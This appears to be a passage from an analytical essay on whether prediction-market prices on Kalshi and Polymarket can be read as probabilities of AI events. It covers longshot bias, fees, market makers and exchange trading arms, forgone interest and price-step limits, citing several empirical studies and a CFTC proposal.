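Returns on longshots were lower in events that offered many contracts and in events on which people spent the most money on longshots. Giving each event equal weight reduces the influence of both kinds of event. The pooled figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%.

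In the second row, cheap contracts lost money even though they won slightly more often than their prices implied. This is because the same pricing error has a larger effect on percentage returns when the price is lower. For example, if a 1-cent contract never wins and a 9-cent contract wins 11% of the time, they win on average half a percentage point more often than their prices imply, but their average return is −39%.

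The last column matters more than the returns for someone who reads prices as probabilities. Its errors look small, but an average over prices from 0 to 10 cents can hide large proportional errors at 1 or 2 cents.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that in technology, the category closest to AI, purchases below 10 cents lost 20.7% when each contract counted equally and 18.9% when pooled. Only the first loss was clearly different from zero. Sports contracts showed no such bias.

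### Separating fees from traders' errors

Fees explain little of what these studies found. In an earlier version of their Kalshi study, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) put the average return at −20% before fees and −22% after. Before fees, one trader's loss is another's gain, but the average return is still negative because every contract counts equally, and the large percentage losses on cheap contracts outweigh the small percentage gains on expensive ones.

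Fees do not appear to have raised the prices of longshots, so they probably do not explain the loss before fees. In Whelan's model, Kalshi's fee makes unlikely outcomes slightly too cheap, but in the data they were too expensive. Kalshi's makers, who paid no fees during the period studied, also lost money on cheap contracts. Overall, makers lost 9.6% and takers 31.5%.

To explain this pattern, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders choose between posting an offer and accepting one, and only those who accept pay a fee. Fees and disagreement among traders couldn't reproduce the losses on their own. The model fitted well once they assumed that traders' average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. They call this bias modest, but for an event with a true probability of 2%, it would raise the average belief to 6.3%. That figure is rough, because they fitted the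 model to average returns in ten broad price ranges and assumed that traders disagree equally widely about every event, however unlikely.

Le's comparison of subjects gives a separate reason to doubt that fees cause the gap between prices and outcomes. Applying Kalshi's formula to each trade gives an average fee of 1.18 cents per contract in politics and 1.33 cents in sports. Yet the average gap was 11.7 percentage points in politics and 0.8 in sports. If fees caused the gap, sports prices shouldn't have been so much more accurate, because sports fees were slightly higher. Polymarket's political prices were also biased during a period when, according to InGame, the platform charged nothing on most trades.

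The Polymarket study tested the effect of fees more directly. In markets without fees, purchases below 10 cents lost 5.2% when each contract counted equally and 20.8% when pooled. In markets with fees, they lost 13.0% by the first measure and gained 10.0% by the second. The two groups are hard to compare because the markets with fees were probably unusual. Oddpool reports that Polymarket introduced fees on 15-minute cryptocurrency bets in early 2026 and extended them to most subjects on March 30, the day after the study's data end. Even so, fees can't have caused the losses in markets that didn't charge them.

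The price that buyers accept seems to matter much more than the fee. With each contract counted equally, people who accepted a seller's offer below 10 cents lost 31.2% before fees, and those who posted their own offer lost 3.5%. Buyers who accept an offer pay the spread as well as the fee, and on a cheap contract an extra cent in price can be far more than Kalshi's fee.

If longshots are overpriced, fees could partly explain why other traders don't sell them until the price is right, but the evidence suggests fees play only a small part. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, simulated buying No whenever a temperature outcome cost 10 cents or less one to two days ahead. The bets won 97.8% of the time but returned −0.13% of the stake before fees and −0.23% after, so the strategy would have lost money even without the fee. Bürgi and colleagues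 suggest that professionals ignored Kalshi's bias because the markets were small, the returns were risky or nobody had yet documented the pattern.

### How far fees can move a 2% estimate

Suppose everyone agrees that an AI accident has a 2% chance. If the market price implies a different chance, a trader can profit on average by accepting an offer at that price, but only if the error is larger than the fee. Traders who accept offers will therefore leave smaller errors uncorrected.

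| Fee paid by the taker | Buys Yes only if it costs less than | Buys No only if Yes costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, technology | 1.91 cents | 2.10 cents |
| Kalshi's formula, without rounding | 1.87 cents | 2.15 cents |
| PredictIt, 10% of gains | 1.80 cents | 2.22 cents |
| Flat 1 cent, or one contract at a time on Kalshi | 1 cent | 3 cents |
| Flat 2 cents through a broker | Never | 4 cents |

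On the main exchanges, fees alone can keep the price of a 2% risk about 0.15 cents away from 2 cents. Makers can narrow this gap, because they pay a quarter of the fee on Kalshi and nothing on Polymarket. The whole-cent prices in the Kalshi study limited precision more, since risks of 1.6% and 2.4% would both round to 2 cents. A flat fee could distort prices much more, but only if most of the people willing to correct them had to pay it.

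Fees also reduce the reward for research. In the earlier example of a subsidised market, a trader who corrected a price from 5% to 2% could expect to gain $12. Under Kalshi's formula, the fee would be $2.10, about a sixth of that gain. Even without the fee, $12 was too little to pay for expert research.

Traders' errors can distort prices much more than fees do. If the 20.7% loss on Polymarket's cheap technology contracts also applied at 2 cents, events at that price would happen about 1.6% of the time. Kalshi's 60% loss would imply a probability of roughly 0.8%, although that loss was measured on contracts close to resolution. Both errors make unlikely events look more likely than they are, and both are larger than any error Kalshi's or Polymarket's standard fees could produce. The exchanges' fees are therefore weak evidence that the profit motive distorts estimates of AI risk, though an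 exchange may also have an interest in who collects the money that takers lose.

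## Market makers and the exchanges' own trading arms

Apart from fees, whatever takers lose on an exchange goes to makers. Some makers are individuals who leave an offer open. Others are trading firms that quote prices all day, and one of those on Kalshi is an affiliate of the exchange. Polymarket displays the midpoint of makers' offers as a probability, so people who only read the price depend on makers' willingness to quote.

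### Trading against someone who knows

Adverse selection can cost a market maker a lot when a contract pays all or nothing. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI company releases a model this month, and outsiders put the chance at 50%. One taker in five knows the answer, and the others buy Yes and No equally often. Of every 50 people who buy Yes, on average ten know that the model is coming and 40 are guessing. The contract pays about 30 of them: the ten who know and about 20 who guess. A market maker that sells Yes for 51 cents therefore pays out an average of 60 cents per contract.

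To break even, the market maker must sell Yes at 60 cents and buy it at 40. In general, if a share α of takers know the outcome, the odds implied by the selling price are the odds that outsiders would give multiplied by (1 + α)/(1 − α), and the odds implied by the buying price are the outsiders' odds divided by the same factor.

| Share of takers who know the outcome | Break-even prices for a 50% chance | Break-even prices for a 2% chance | Midpoint for a 2% chance |
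|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 and 52.5 cents | 1.8 and 2.2 cents | 2.0% |
| 20% | 40 and 60 cents | 1.3 and 3.0 cents | 2.2% |
| 50% | 25 and 75 cents | 0.7 and 5.8 cents | 3.2% |

For an even chance, the midpoint between the market maker's buying and selling prices stays at 50% however many insiders there are. For a small risk, more insiders raise the midpoint, because the selling price has more room to rise than the buying price has to fall. If half the takers know the outcome, the midpoint is 3.2% for a risk that outsiders put at 2%, even though the market maker only breaks even.

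A wider gap between buying and selling prices can also drive away the customers who pay for the insiders' gains. In the 50% example, suppose half of the guessers refuse to trade at 40 and 60 cents. Insiders then make up a third of takers, and the break-even selling price rises to 67 cents. If half of the remaining guessers leave, the price rises to 75 cents. Eventually the market maker does better to stop quoting, and readers are left with the price of an old trade or the midpoint of two distant offers.

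### Makers' losses and gains on Kalshi

In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) looked for this effect in 41.6 million Kalshi trades from July 2021 to March 2026. They compared 15,516 "single-name" markets, which concern one company or person, with 462,651 "broad-based" markets on subjects such as inflation, share indices and cryptocurrency prices. A few people may know in advance what a company will do, but not where a share index will close.

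The main measure is how far net buying over five minutes moves the odds. The effect was roughly twice as large in single-name markets, and almost none of it reversed afterwards. In those markets, purchases on the side that eventually won moved the odds about 15 times as much per contract as purchases on the losing side. This is good evidence that some takers were well informed, but not that they were insiders, because purchases on the winning side had about the same average effect in weather markets, where nobody can have inside knowledge of tomorrow's temperature.

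Makers charged only a little more to trade in single-name markets, though on the theory above they should charge much more. Takers paid about 3 cents more than the midpoint on average, which at a price of 50 cents is enough to cover a maker's losses if no more than 6% of takers know the outcome. In the comparison with the most up-to-date quotes, the extra charge in single-name markets was around one cent. Yet makers earned over twice as much per contract in those markets.

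| | Single-name markets | Broad-based markets |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' average profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |
| Contracts on which makers won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average gain when they won | 16.3 cents | 24.2 cents |
| Average loss when they lost | 23.1 cents | 26.6 cents |
| Average price of Yes minus frequency of Yes | 4.5 points | 0.2 points |

These profits are before fees and assume that makers held every contract until it resolved. The profits came from takers who overpaid for Yes contracts. In single-name markets, 61% of the contracts that takers bought were Yes, but only a third of contracts, weighted by volume, resolved that way. Yes contracts priced in the forties paid out 37% of the time. Makers lost money to informed takers but made more from overly optimistic ones.

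Both groups traded in a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026. Members of a student fraternity learned of the family's plans from a relative of Bezos and bought No, and the price of Yes fell from roughly 70 to 30 cents. Market makers still earned $29,274 over the life of the market because other people kept buying Yes.

Makers did worse in the market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" in an earnings interview. An executive said "Warner Brothers" and the price jumped, but Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase. Traders who realised this bought No, and makers lost $75,754 on the market overall. The winners only had to read the rules carefully and needed no inside information. A contract that depends on a definition of AGI offers such traders the same opportunity.

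Market makers can predict some of these losses from how one-sided recent trading has been. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading at prices between 30 and 70 cents into blocks of $500. In single-name markets, makers lost an average of $12 on blocks that followed the most one-sided fifth of trading, and gained between $36 and $46 on the others. Broad-based markets showed no such pattern. Makers therefore have the most reason to withdraw when informed people are trading, which is also when outside readers could learn the most from the price.

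Competition among makers hasn't removed the overpricing of Yes. A maker that only sold Yes in every single-name market would have earned $9.9 million, compared with $4.6 million for quoting both sides. But its results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst fifth would all have come from markets that resolved Yes. Makers therefore tend to quote both sides and profit from the takers' error without eliminating it. The error grew during 2025 as trading on Kalshi expanded.

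### Contracts about one AI company

Contracts on what OpenAI or Anthropic will do are single-name contracts. Bartlett and O'Hara's sample includes 41 markets on OpenAI's governance, but these made up only 0.4% of single-name volume. Nearly half of all single-name volume came from markets on which words people would use in speeches, earnings calls and press conferences, so the sample's averages are only indirect evidence about markets on AI companies.

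Still, the conditions are similar. Employees know release dates before the public does, and many people who bet on AI companies are presumably enthusiasts. If the average error applied, a contract at 45 cents would indicate a chance of about 37%. If takers prefer Yes whatever it stands for, the error also depends on how the question is worded. A contract that pays if an accident happens would then overstate the risk, while one that pays if a company goes the year without an accident would understate it.

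Profit-seeking market makers have little reason to correct all of this error, though they don't create it. The remaining error shifts the price much as a bookmaker's markup on a popular team does, even though nobody sets the price alone.

### Earning at settlement

A market maker in shares typically buys at one price, sells at a slightly higher one and tries to end the day holding nothing. Makers on prediction markets tend to keep what they buy. Bartlett and O'Hara used blockchain records from Polymarket and found that makers held 92% of their positions in single-event markets until the outcome was known.

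Zang and colleagues offer a theory of why this is profitable. Suppose the probability is 50% and the next piece of news will move it to either 40% or 60%. A maker that has offered Yes at 55 cents will lose to whoever sees good news first. It avoids this by selling Yes at 60 cents or more and buying at 40 or less, so informed traders have nothing to gain from its offers. Its customers are people who misjudge the news, such as someone who pays 65 cents for a contract now worth 60. The maker then holds No, which it has in effect bought for 35 cents when it is worth 40, and collects its profit at settlement.

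Competition can lower the maker's price toward 60 cents but not below it. After the news arrives, the midpoint of 40 and 60 stays at 50%, which is wrong by ten points whichever way the news went. Makers in the model can't revise posted offers, but real makers can, so the error would last only until they did.

Zang and colleagues examined 738,393 trades over about 24 hours in 275 of Polymarket's five-minute markets on whether Bitcoin will rise or fall. They identified 407 accounts that regularly acted as market makers. Together, these accounts earned $45,300 after fees, 91.4% of it at settlement. The contracts they held paid out 56.8% of the time. Ordinary customers lost $66,700.

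That 91.4% leaves out 44 accounts that traded in a similar way and lost $16,300, so it describes only makers who did well. Five-minute bets on Bitcoin are also very different from a bet on AI in 2030, because nobody can know Bitcoin's next move for certain and a maker's money is tied up for only a few minutes.

Zang and colleagues also report that which side was underpriced depended on how the price moved. Contracts at around 29 cents won 7% of the time when the price moved steadily in one direction and 37% when it kept reversing. However, they classified each market by its whole price path, which a trader can't know in advance, and longshots naturally lose more often in markets where the price never reversed. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the prices were wrong at the time.

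It is also uncertain whether makers keep informed traders away. Zang and colleagues infer that they do from where the profit arises, since makers who left offers open to traders with news would lose money at settlement. The Kalshi data support a different explanation, in which informed traders do take makers' offers and makers recover those losses from optimists. In both the Bezos and Netflix markets, informed takers traded at makers' expense. Under either explanation, makers can earn a steady profit without forecasting any single event better than the market does.

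### The cost of buying every outcome

Market makers' markups add up when a question has many possible answers. On Polymarket, each answer has its own Yes/No contract, so someone who buys Yes on every answer pays a markup on each contract for a set that will pay exactly $1.

Zang and colleagues identified 16,036 Polymarket events with between two and ten possible answers, exactly one of which came true. In 9,988 of them, people had traded every answer in both directions, which let the researchers estimate the cost of buying the full set of answers. The excess over $1 rose by about 6 cents for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of answers. By that estimate, a set of ten answers costs nearly 10 cents more than a set of two.

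Market makers' markups over the midpoint accounted for 96% of the increase. Bundles of unrelated contracts showed about half the increase, as expected if each contract carries its own charge. The increase disappeared when the latest trade in every answer was for at least 100 contracts, so it came from small trades. Spreads also explained the excess in the earlier example of Anthropic's stock-market value.

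Midpoints were less reliable when the outcome was further away. Averaged over the life of an event, they added up to about the same total however many answers there were. But Zang and colleagues found that this average compares events at different stages of their lives. When they compared events at the same distance from resolution, midpoints added up to more for questions with more answers:

| Time left before resolution | Extra in the sum of midpoints, ten answers compared with two |
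|---|---|
| Less than a day | 1.4 cents |
| 1 to 7 days | 8 cents |
| 7 to 30 days | 13 cents |
| More than 30 days | 10 cents |

Part of this may be measurement error, because Zang and colleagues had to construct midpoints from past trades rather than live offers. For a question such as which company will have the best AI model next month, midpoints rescaled to add up to 100% are a better guide than Yes prices, although this won't fully correct the prices of companies unlikely to win.

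### Who wins and who loses on Polymarket

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, covers 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted offers that turned out well, while unsuccessful ones accepted other people's offers. In an interview for Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), three of the researchers said that about 40% of users were in profit and that the top 0.1% of traders took roughly half of all gains.

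Concentrated winnings could make prices more accurate if they leave good forecasters with more to bet. But a trader can also get rich by selling to people who overpay, without knowing much about the events. Akey and colleagues found that a trader's results in one month only modestly predicted results in the next, and they caution that even this may reflect how the sample was selected rather than skill. The concentration of profits is therefore weak evidence that the people with the most money on Polymarket know the most about AI.

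### What exchanges offer outside market makers

An exchange earns fees only if people can trade, so it has reason to pay firms to keep quoting prices. Bartlett and O'Hara describe two Kalshi programmes. In the first, designated firms must quote both buy and sell prices, and in return they receive lower fees and adjusted position limits. The trading firm Susquehanna was reportedly the first to join. The second pays ordinary members small rewards for posting offers that improve the order book.

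Unlike the subsidy in an LMSR market, these payments reward a narrow spread and don't reward anyone for finding out whether its midpoint is a good probability estimate. A narrow spread still helps readers in one respect, since a midpoint between 43 and 45 cents is more precise than one between 30 and 58.

Citadel Securities, IMC and Hudson River Trading, all major market makers in shares, also stayed out of these markets during the period Bartlett and O'Hara studied, partly because they had no way to hedge. A firm that sells options on a company's shares can limit its risk by buying the shares, but no other asset reliably pays out when an AI company misses a release date.

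Kalshi has tried to make market making more attractive. Its clearing house has asked for permission to let a few large traders post less than full collateral on some contracts (Tupikova 2026, *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*). At present, a firm that sells Yes at 3 cents must set aside 97 cents until the contract resolves or the firm closes its position. A lower requirement would make it cheaper to bet against overpriced longshots, but only for the traders who qualified.

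### Kalshi Trading

Kalshi also has its own market maker, an affiliate called Kalshi Trading. Kalshi says on its website, "With Kalshi, there is no house. We don't win when our customers lose," and advertises that users, not Kalshi, set the odds. In *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, Davis-Diver (2026) sets out the critics' case that Kalshi Trading does win when the customers on the other side of its bets lose. Davis-Diver also argues that outside trading firms receive exclusive benefits on top of their existing advantages, so ordinary users often bet against professionals whether the market maker is Kalshi Trading or an outside firm.

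Kalshi's claim is accurate for a trade between two unrelated customers, where the exchange collects its fee whoever wins, but not for the affiliated companies as a whole when Kalshi Trading takes one side. Kalshi said in 2025 that big institutional market makers accounted for only about 5% of matched bids, and that over 2,000 smaller ones supplied the rest. If so, most customers aren't trading against a large firm. But the 5% figure covers all big institutions across an exchange dominated by sport, so it doesn't show how much trading Kalshi Trading does in any particular AI contract.

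If an exchange's trading arm did as well as the average maker in single-name markets, the two companies together would earn about twice as much from a contract when the arm took one side of it as when the exchange only collected the taker's fee. The average maker in those markets earned 1.91 cents per contract, and Kalshi charges takers at most 1.75 cents.

Running a trading arm changes an exchange's incentives as well as its income. The exchange has a reason to want persistent winners to leave. It also gains when takers overpay for Yes, so it has less reason to warn the public that a price is probably too high.

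### The regulator's proposal

On July 30, 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed rules for exchanges whose affiliates trade on them. Existing rules generally allow such trading, subject to broad principles on conflicts of interest and fair access. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), some exchanges have adopted safeguards voluntarily, but these vary and an exchange could drop them at any time.

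The proposal would ban an affiliated trading firm from trading on the main type of licensed exchange, the type to which Kalshi belongs, unless the firm is a genuine market maker. To qualify, it would have to meet these conditions:

- The exchange fills the affiliate's orders last at each price, even if the affiliate posted them first.
- The affiliate continuously quotes both sides, keeps within limits on its spread and doesn't trade for its own account on the direction of the price.
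- An outside company monitors the affiliate's finances and the exchange's handling of conflicts, and certifies compliance every year.
- Customers receive a notice about the affiliate before they place orders in each session.

The exchange would also need offices separate from its affiliate's and systems that keep non-public information from the affiliate. The two could share administrative staff such as accountants, but not other employees. The exchange would have to offer outside members any incentives it gave its affiliate, on terms at least as good.

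The CFTC's rules were still a proposal, with comments due by October 5, 2026. The agency asked 77 questions, some about banning affiliates outright and others about lighter requirements, so the final rules could differ substantially.

Two of the conditions may be less effective than they appear. Filling the affiliate's orders last at each price protects outside market makers only when there are some. If Kalshi Trading were the only firm quoting a contract on AI accidents, it would still get every trade. The ban on directional trading is also hard to reconcile with the evidence on how market makers earn money. A firm can quote both sides, sell far more Yes than it buys because customers are optimistic about Yes, and end up with a large bet that the event won't happen. Regulators would have to decide whether the firm took that position deliberately or accumulated it by filling customers' orders.

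### Does a trading arm turn an exchange back into a bookmaker?

In the theorem by Zhu and colleagues, the bookmaker sets its price between its own belief and the crowd's because nobody else can offer its customers a better price. An exchange's trading arm can do the same only if other market makers are absent or can't compete.

In the earlier accident example, the operator puts the risk at 2% and customers average 10%. The price of Yes depends heavily on what the operator's trading arm does and whom it faces, even if its belief is the same in every case:

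| Situation | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| The operator has no trading arm | 10 cents |
| The arm bets as cautiously as any customer and has a tenth of all the money | 9.2 cents |
| The arm bets in the same way and has half of all the money | 6 cents |
| The arm is the only trader that sets prices, and charges no margin | 4.5 cents |
| A rival market maker also believes 2%, has costs of half a cent per contract and undercuts the arm | 2.5 cents |

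The second and third cases follow from the rule that the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief. In both, the trading arm's belief is just one more in that average. Only the fourth case matches the theorem's description of a bookmaker. The last case resembles competition between bookmakers, and it also gives the best estimate in the table if the professionals are right.

An exchange that owns a trading arm is not necessarily a bookmaker. On a busy contract, such as one about which company will have the top model this month, outside market makers can undercut an arm that charges too much. Bartlett and O'Hara argue that no market maker on a competitive order book can set prices as a bookmaker does. Their argument depends on competition, though, and a contract on an unlikely catastrophe may attract no outside market makers.

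An arm could gain the same power on a busier contract by using the exchange's information. An exchange knows which accounts have won and can see who is trading. If it shared this with its arm, the arm could withdraw its offers whenever a known winner became active, leaving outside makers to take the losses. Those makers would then face a larger share of informed takers. This adverse selection would lead them to widen their spreads and perhaps leave, which would make the arm a monopolist. The proposed separation of staff and data is meant to prevent this, so it matters more for AI contracts than the rule on whose orders come last.

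The answer for a given contract therefore depends on how much of the quoting the arm does, whether outside firms get equal terms and what the arm learns from the exchange. Readers can't check the arm's share of the quoting on Kalshi, because the exchange's public data show every trade but don't identify the accounts behind them. They can see whether a contract has many offers at several prices, but one firm might have made all of those offers.

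## Small probabilities and distant dates

The standard fees on Kalshi and Polymarket can keep the price of a contract on a 2% risk about 0.15 cents away from 2 cents. The wait for payment can keep the price up to 14 cents away if the contract runs for four years and traders earn no interest on their stakes. Contracts on AGI often run for years. Contracts on AI catastrophes are the hardest to read as probabilities because they may combine a long wait with a small probability.

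### The time-value band

Someone who buys a contract that resolves in 2030 gives up the interest the money could have earned until then. The *discount factor*, *d*, is the amount that would grow to $1 by the time the contract resolves. At 4% annual interest, *d* is 96.15 cents for one year and 85.5 cents for four.

Suppose that every trader puts the chance of an event at *q*, cares only about expected profit and earns no interest from the operator. A Yes contract is worth *qd* today, so nobody will pay more than that for it. A No contract is worth (1 − *q*)*d* today. When Yes costs *p*, No costs 1 − *p*, so buying No is worthwhile only if

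1 − p < (1 − q)d, which means p > 1 − (1 − q)d

Nobody therefore has a reason to correct a price anywhere in the range

qd ≤ p ≤ 1 − (1 − q)d

This range is the *time-value band*. For a 2% risk with a year left, it extends from 0.02 × 0.9615 = 1.9 cents to 1 − 0.98 × 0.9615 = 5.8 cents. The band widens quickly as the date gets further away.

| Time to resolution | Band if everyone believes 2% | Band if everyone believes 50% |
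|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 to 2.3 cents | 49.8 to 50.2 cents |
| 1 year | 1.9 to 5.8 cents | 48.1 to 51.9 cents |
| 2 years | 1.8 to 9.4 cents | 46.2 to 53.8 cents |
| 4 years | 1.7 to 16.2 cents | 42.7 to 57.3 cents |
| 10 years | 1.4 to 33.8 cents | 33.8 to 66.2 cents |

The band is 1 − *d* wide at every probability. It is centred on the belief when the probability is 50%, but for a 2% risk, 98% of the band lies above the belief, so almost any error makes the risk look too high.

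The width of the band also equals the present value of the interest on the $1 that backs each pair of Yes and No contracts, so an operator that keeps the interest earns the width of the band, in today's money, on each pair.

Page and Clemen derived the same condition in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), but started from the price and worked out which beliefs give no reason to trade. With a year to run and interest at 4%, a price of 5 cents is compatible with any shared belief from 1.2% to 5.2%. With four years to run, the range is zero to 5.8%, because even someone certain that the event won't happen has no reason to buy No until Yes costs more than 14.5 cents.

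The band can also explain why prices differ between two exchanges. The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. If the contracts had the same terms, a trader could have bought Yes at 11 cents on one exchange and No at 85 cents on the other. The pair would have cost 96 cents and paid $1 after about a year, a return of 4.2% before fees. Unless the exchanges paid interest on these positions, that is hardly better than a savings account at 4%.

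### Why prices tend towards the top of the band

If everyone agreed, nobody would trade and the price could be anywhere in the band. In practice, a few people will buy Yes at almost any low price. They may think the risk is much higher than others do, enjoy a long-odds bet or want insurance. They keep raising their bids until someone sells, and people who think the probability is 2% don't sell until the price reaches the top of the band.

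A small share of the money can be enough to raise the price far above the average belief. Suppose that people who believe the probability is 2% hold 99% of the money, people who believe it is 20% hold the other 1%, and everyone stakes all they have on any contract that costs less than they think it is worth. If traders lost no interest on their stakes, the price would be 2 cents, because the majority has more than enough money to take the other side of every bet. If stakes are instead tied up for four years without earning interest, the minority will pay up to 17.1 cents and the majority won't sell for less than 16.2 cents. The price is then 16.2 cents, although the average belief, weighted by money, is only 2.2%.

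Nothing similar pushes the price down. Even people who believe the risk is zero won't sell Yes below 14.5 cents, because they lose the same interest as everyone else.

Page and Clemen show that this also happens when beliefs vary smoothly. When the price is low, most of the range of beliefs that keeps people out of the market is below that price. In the example of a 5-cent price and a one-year wait, the range extends 3.8 percentage points below the price and only 0.2 above. The interest traders would forgo therefore keeps out more sellers than buyers, which raises the price. For expensive contracts, it keeps out more buyers, which lowers the price. In their simulations with 10,000 traders, prices moved towards 50% both when traders cared only about expected profit and when they were cautious.

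This model leaves out traders' ability to sell before a contract resolves. However, someone who buys No at the top of the band gains from selling early only if the price of Yes falls faster than it would from the passage of time alone. If everyone continues to put the probability at 2%, the top of the band drops from 16.2 cents with four years left to 5.8 cents with one year left. The No contract rises from 83.8 to 94.2 cents, a return of just 4% a year. A reader following the price of Yes would see the apparent risk fall by almost two-thirds without any news.

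### Evidence on distant contracts

To test their prediction, Page and Clemen collected 512,612 trades from 1,787 Intrade markets. They included only markets that lasted about a month or longer, and the average was 205 days. Some markets were closely linked, such as those on rival candidates, so they sorted the markets into 597 groups and drew ten trades from each group at a time. This kept a few busy elections from dominating the results.

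Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias toward 50 cents was stronger when resolution was more than 100 days away, as the model predicts.

Lost interest at ordinary rates can't account for all of this. If every trader put the probability at 15.3% and had to wait 205 days for payment, lost interest at 4% a year could raise the price to 17.1 cents at most. A price of 20 cents would require lost interest of nearly 11% a year. Page and Clemen also tested a simple strategy, buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those below. It returned an average of 9.55% on the later half of the markets, and the profit disappeared only at a discount rate of 25% a year.

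They suggest that traders might demand so much because gamblers want their money back to bet again and skilled traders have better uses for theirs. Someone who expects to gain 2% on each trade can make more than 10% from five trades in succession, but not with money committed to a single contract for a year. The bias persisted even though Intrade paid a bank's rate of interest on balances over $20,000.

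The results fit the theory worst at extreme prices, where AI catastrophes belong. Under the model, prices very close to $0 or $1 shouldn't exist a year ahead, because nobody trading for profit would take one side of the bet. Page and Clemen observed trades at such prices, and the most extreme prices seemed fairly accurate. They suspect that the people who still trade at these prices have other motives, such as enjoying gambling or wanting to influence what the public sees. So these data don't justify multiplying every 2-cent price by a standard correction.

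Le's later study of Kalshi partly supports this. The average value of *b*, the power to which the odds implied by prices must be raised to match outcomes, rose from 0.99 in the last hour before closing to 1.32 more than a month ahead. If the other term in Le's equation is zero, a value of 1.32 turns a price of 20 cents into a probability of about 14%, close to the Intrade result. But political prices were no more biased beyond a month (1.73) than between two days and a month ahead (1.83), which a cost that grows with the length of the wait can't explain. The study also pools trades from before and after Kalshi began paying interest, so it doesn't show whether interest reduced the bias.

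### Who receives the interest

An operator can shrink the band by paying interest on the money behind open positions. Kalshi does this for all its contracts, including those on AI. In December 2026 it paid 3.5% a year on both cash and positions. To earn it, a customer must be eligible in the United States or its territories and keep an average balance of at least $250. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced the scheme and told customers, in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, that they no longer had to choose between earning interest and trading.

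For a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere, interest of 3.5% removes most of the problem. The top of the band for a 2% risk four years away falls from 16.2 cents to about 4 cents. A customer with $200 in the account earns no interest, and so still has no reason to sell below 16.2 cents. But a few customers with larger balances can correct the price for everyone if they don't have better uses for their money.

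Polymarket pays 4% interest on bets, but only for a list of events. It says the purpose is "to keep long-term pricing accurate", so the company recognises that a long wait for payout can distort a price. In March 2026 the list had 13 entries, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. It included the 2028 presidential election but nothing about AI, so a bet on AGI by the same date earned no interest.

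The two companies also fund the payments differently. Kalshi pays customers interest on their positions, valued at the last traded price. Since the prices of Yes and No add up to $1, Kalshi owes interest on the whole dollar behind each pair if both holders qualify. Polymarket pays from its own treasury. According to Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens*, $1 of pUSD, a digital token, backs each pair and stays in a blockchain contract until traders redeem or cancel the pair.

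Neither company's account of its scheme gives the return that the operator or anyone else earns on customers' dollars, but the possible income is large compared with fees. An operator that earned 4% and paid customers nothing would collect 17 cents over four years on each pair of contracts, more than 100 times Kalshi's fee on a trade at 2 cents. If it paid customers 3.5%, it would still keep about 2 cents, 15 times the fee.

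This income depends on *open interest*, the value of unsettled contracts, rather than on how often people trade. An operator that keeps the interest can profit from a contract on a distant catastrophe that hardly anyone trades, as long as money remains in it. It has a direct financial reason not to narrow the band. An operator that passes the interest on gives up that income but may attract more trading and deposits.

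The smaller deposits that Kalshi wants to allow some large traders would also narrow the band, because those traders would give up less interest.

### The smallest price step

Even an operator that pays full interest can't display a risk smaller than its lowest price allows. Le describes Kalshi's contracts as trading between 1 and 99 cents. With one-cent steps, the lowest price is 1 cent, which is ten times too high for a 0.1% risk. If the risk rose fivefold to 0.5%, the price could stay at 1 cent.

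A trader who knows the risk is 0.1% can buy No at 99 cents and expect to gain 0.9 cents before fees. If the position earned no interest, the trade would beat a 4% annual return only in the last 12 weeks before resolution. The trader also couldn't offer to sell Yes at 0.1 cents, the price that would show readers the correct probability.

Polymarket quotes some prices in tenths of a cent. In early November 2026, its contract on whether Anthropic's stock-market value would be above $2.5 trillion by December 31, 2027 priced Yes at 0.3 cents and No at 99.8 cents. Polymarket didn't pay interest on AI contracts, so someone certain of No could gain only 0.2 cents by buying it, less than three weeks' interest at 4%. Unless traders expected the contract to settle very quickly, a reader therefore couldn't tell from these prices whether they put the probability at zero or 0.3%.

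Finer price steps alone help little with distant events. If traders could earn 4% elsewhere, the band for a 0.1% risk with a year to run reaches 3.9 cents when the market pays no interest and about 0.6 cents when it pays 3.5%. With the narrower band, a one-cent step becomes the main obstacle to an accurate price, so an operator needs both interest and fine steps.

It could also make the probability larger by asking about a longer period. A risk of 0.1% a year is about 1% over ten years, which a one-cent step can express. But over ten years without interest, the band for a 1% risk extends to 33 cents. It would be simpler to have the contract pay $10 instead of $1, so each one-cent step represents a tenth of a percentage point. The seller would then have to set aside nearly $10 per contract, which is another reason to pay interest on that money.

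### Contracts on human extinction

A Yes contract on human extinction is worth nothing to its owner if held until resolution, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to collect the dollar. Neither interest nor finer price steps can fix this.

The No contract pays in every future in which its owner could spend the money, so to that owner it is as good as a certain dollar, worth *d* today. The price of Yes can therefore be anywhere between zero and 1 − *d* without giving anyone who plans to hold the contract a reason to correct it. Over four years at 4% annual interest, with no interest paid on positions, that range is zero to 14.5 cents, whether the trader puts the risk at 0.1% or 50%.

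A buyer of Yes might still profit by selling to someone more frightened after bad news. That would be a bet on other people's fear, and the last buyer would still get nothing. People might also buy Yes to draw attention to the danger, the sort of motive Page and Clemen suspected behind extreme prices. A commercial exchange could earn fees and interest from such a contract, but the contract's price wouldn't measure the risk.

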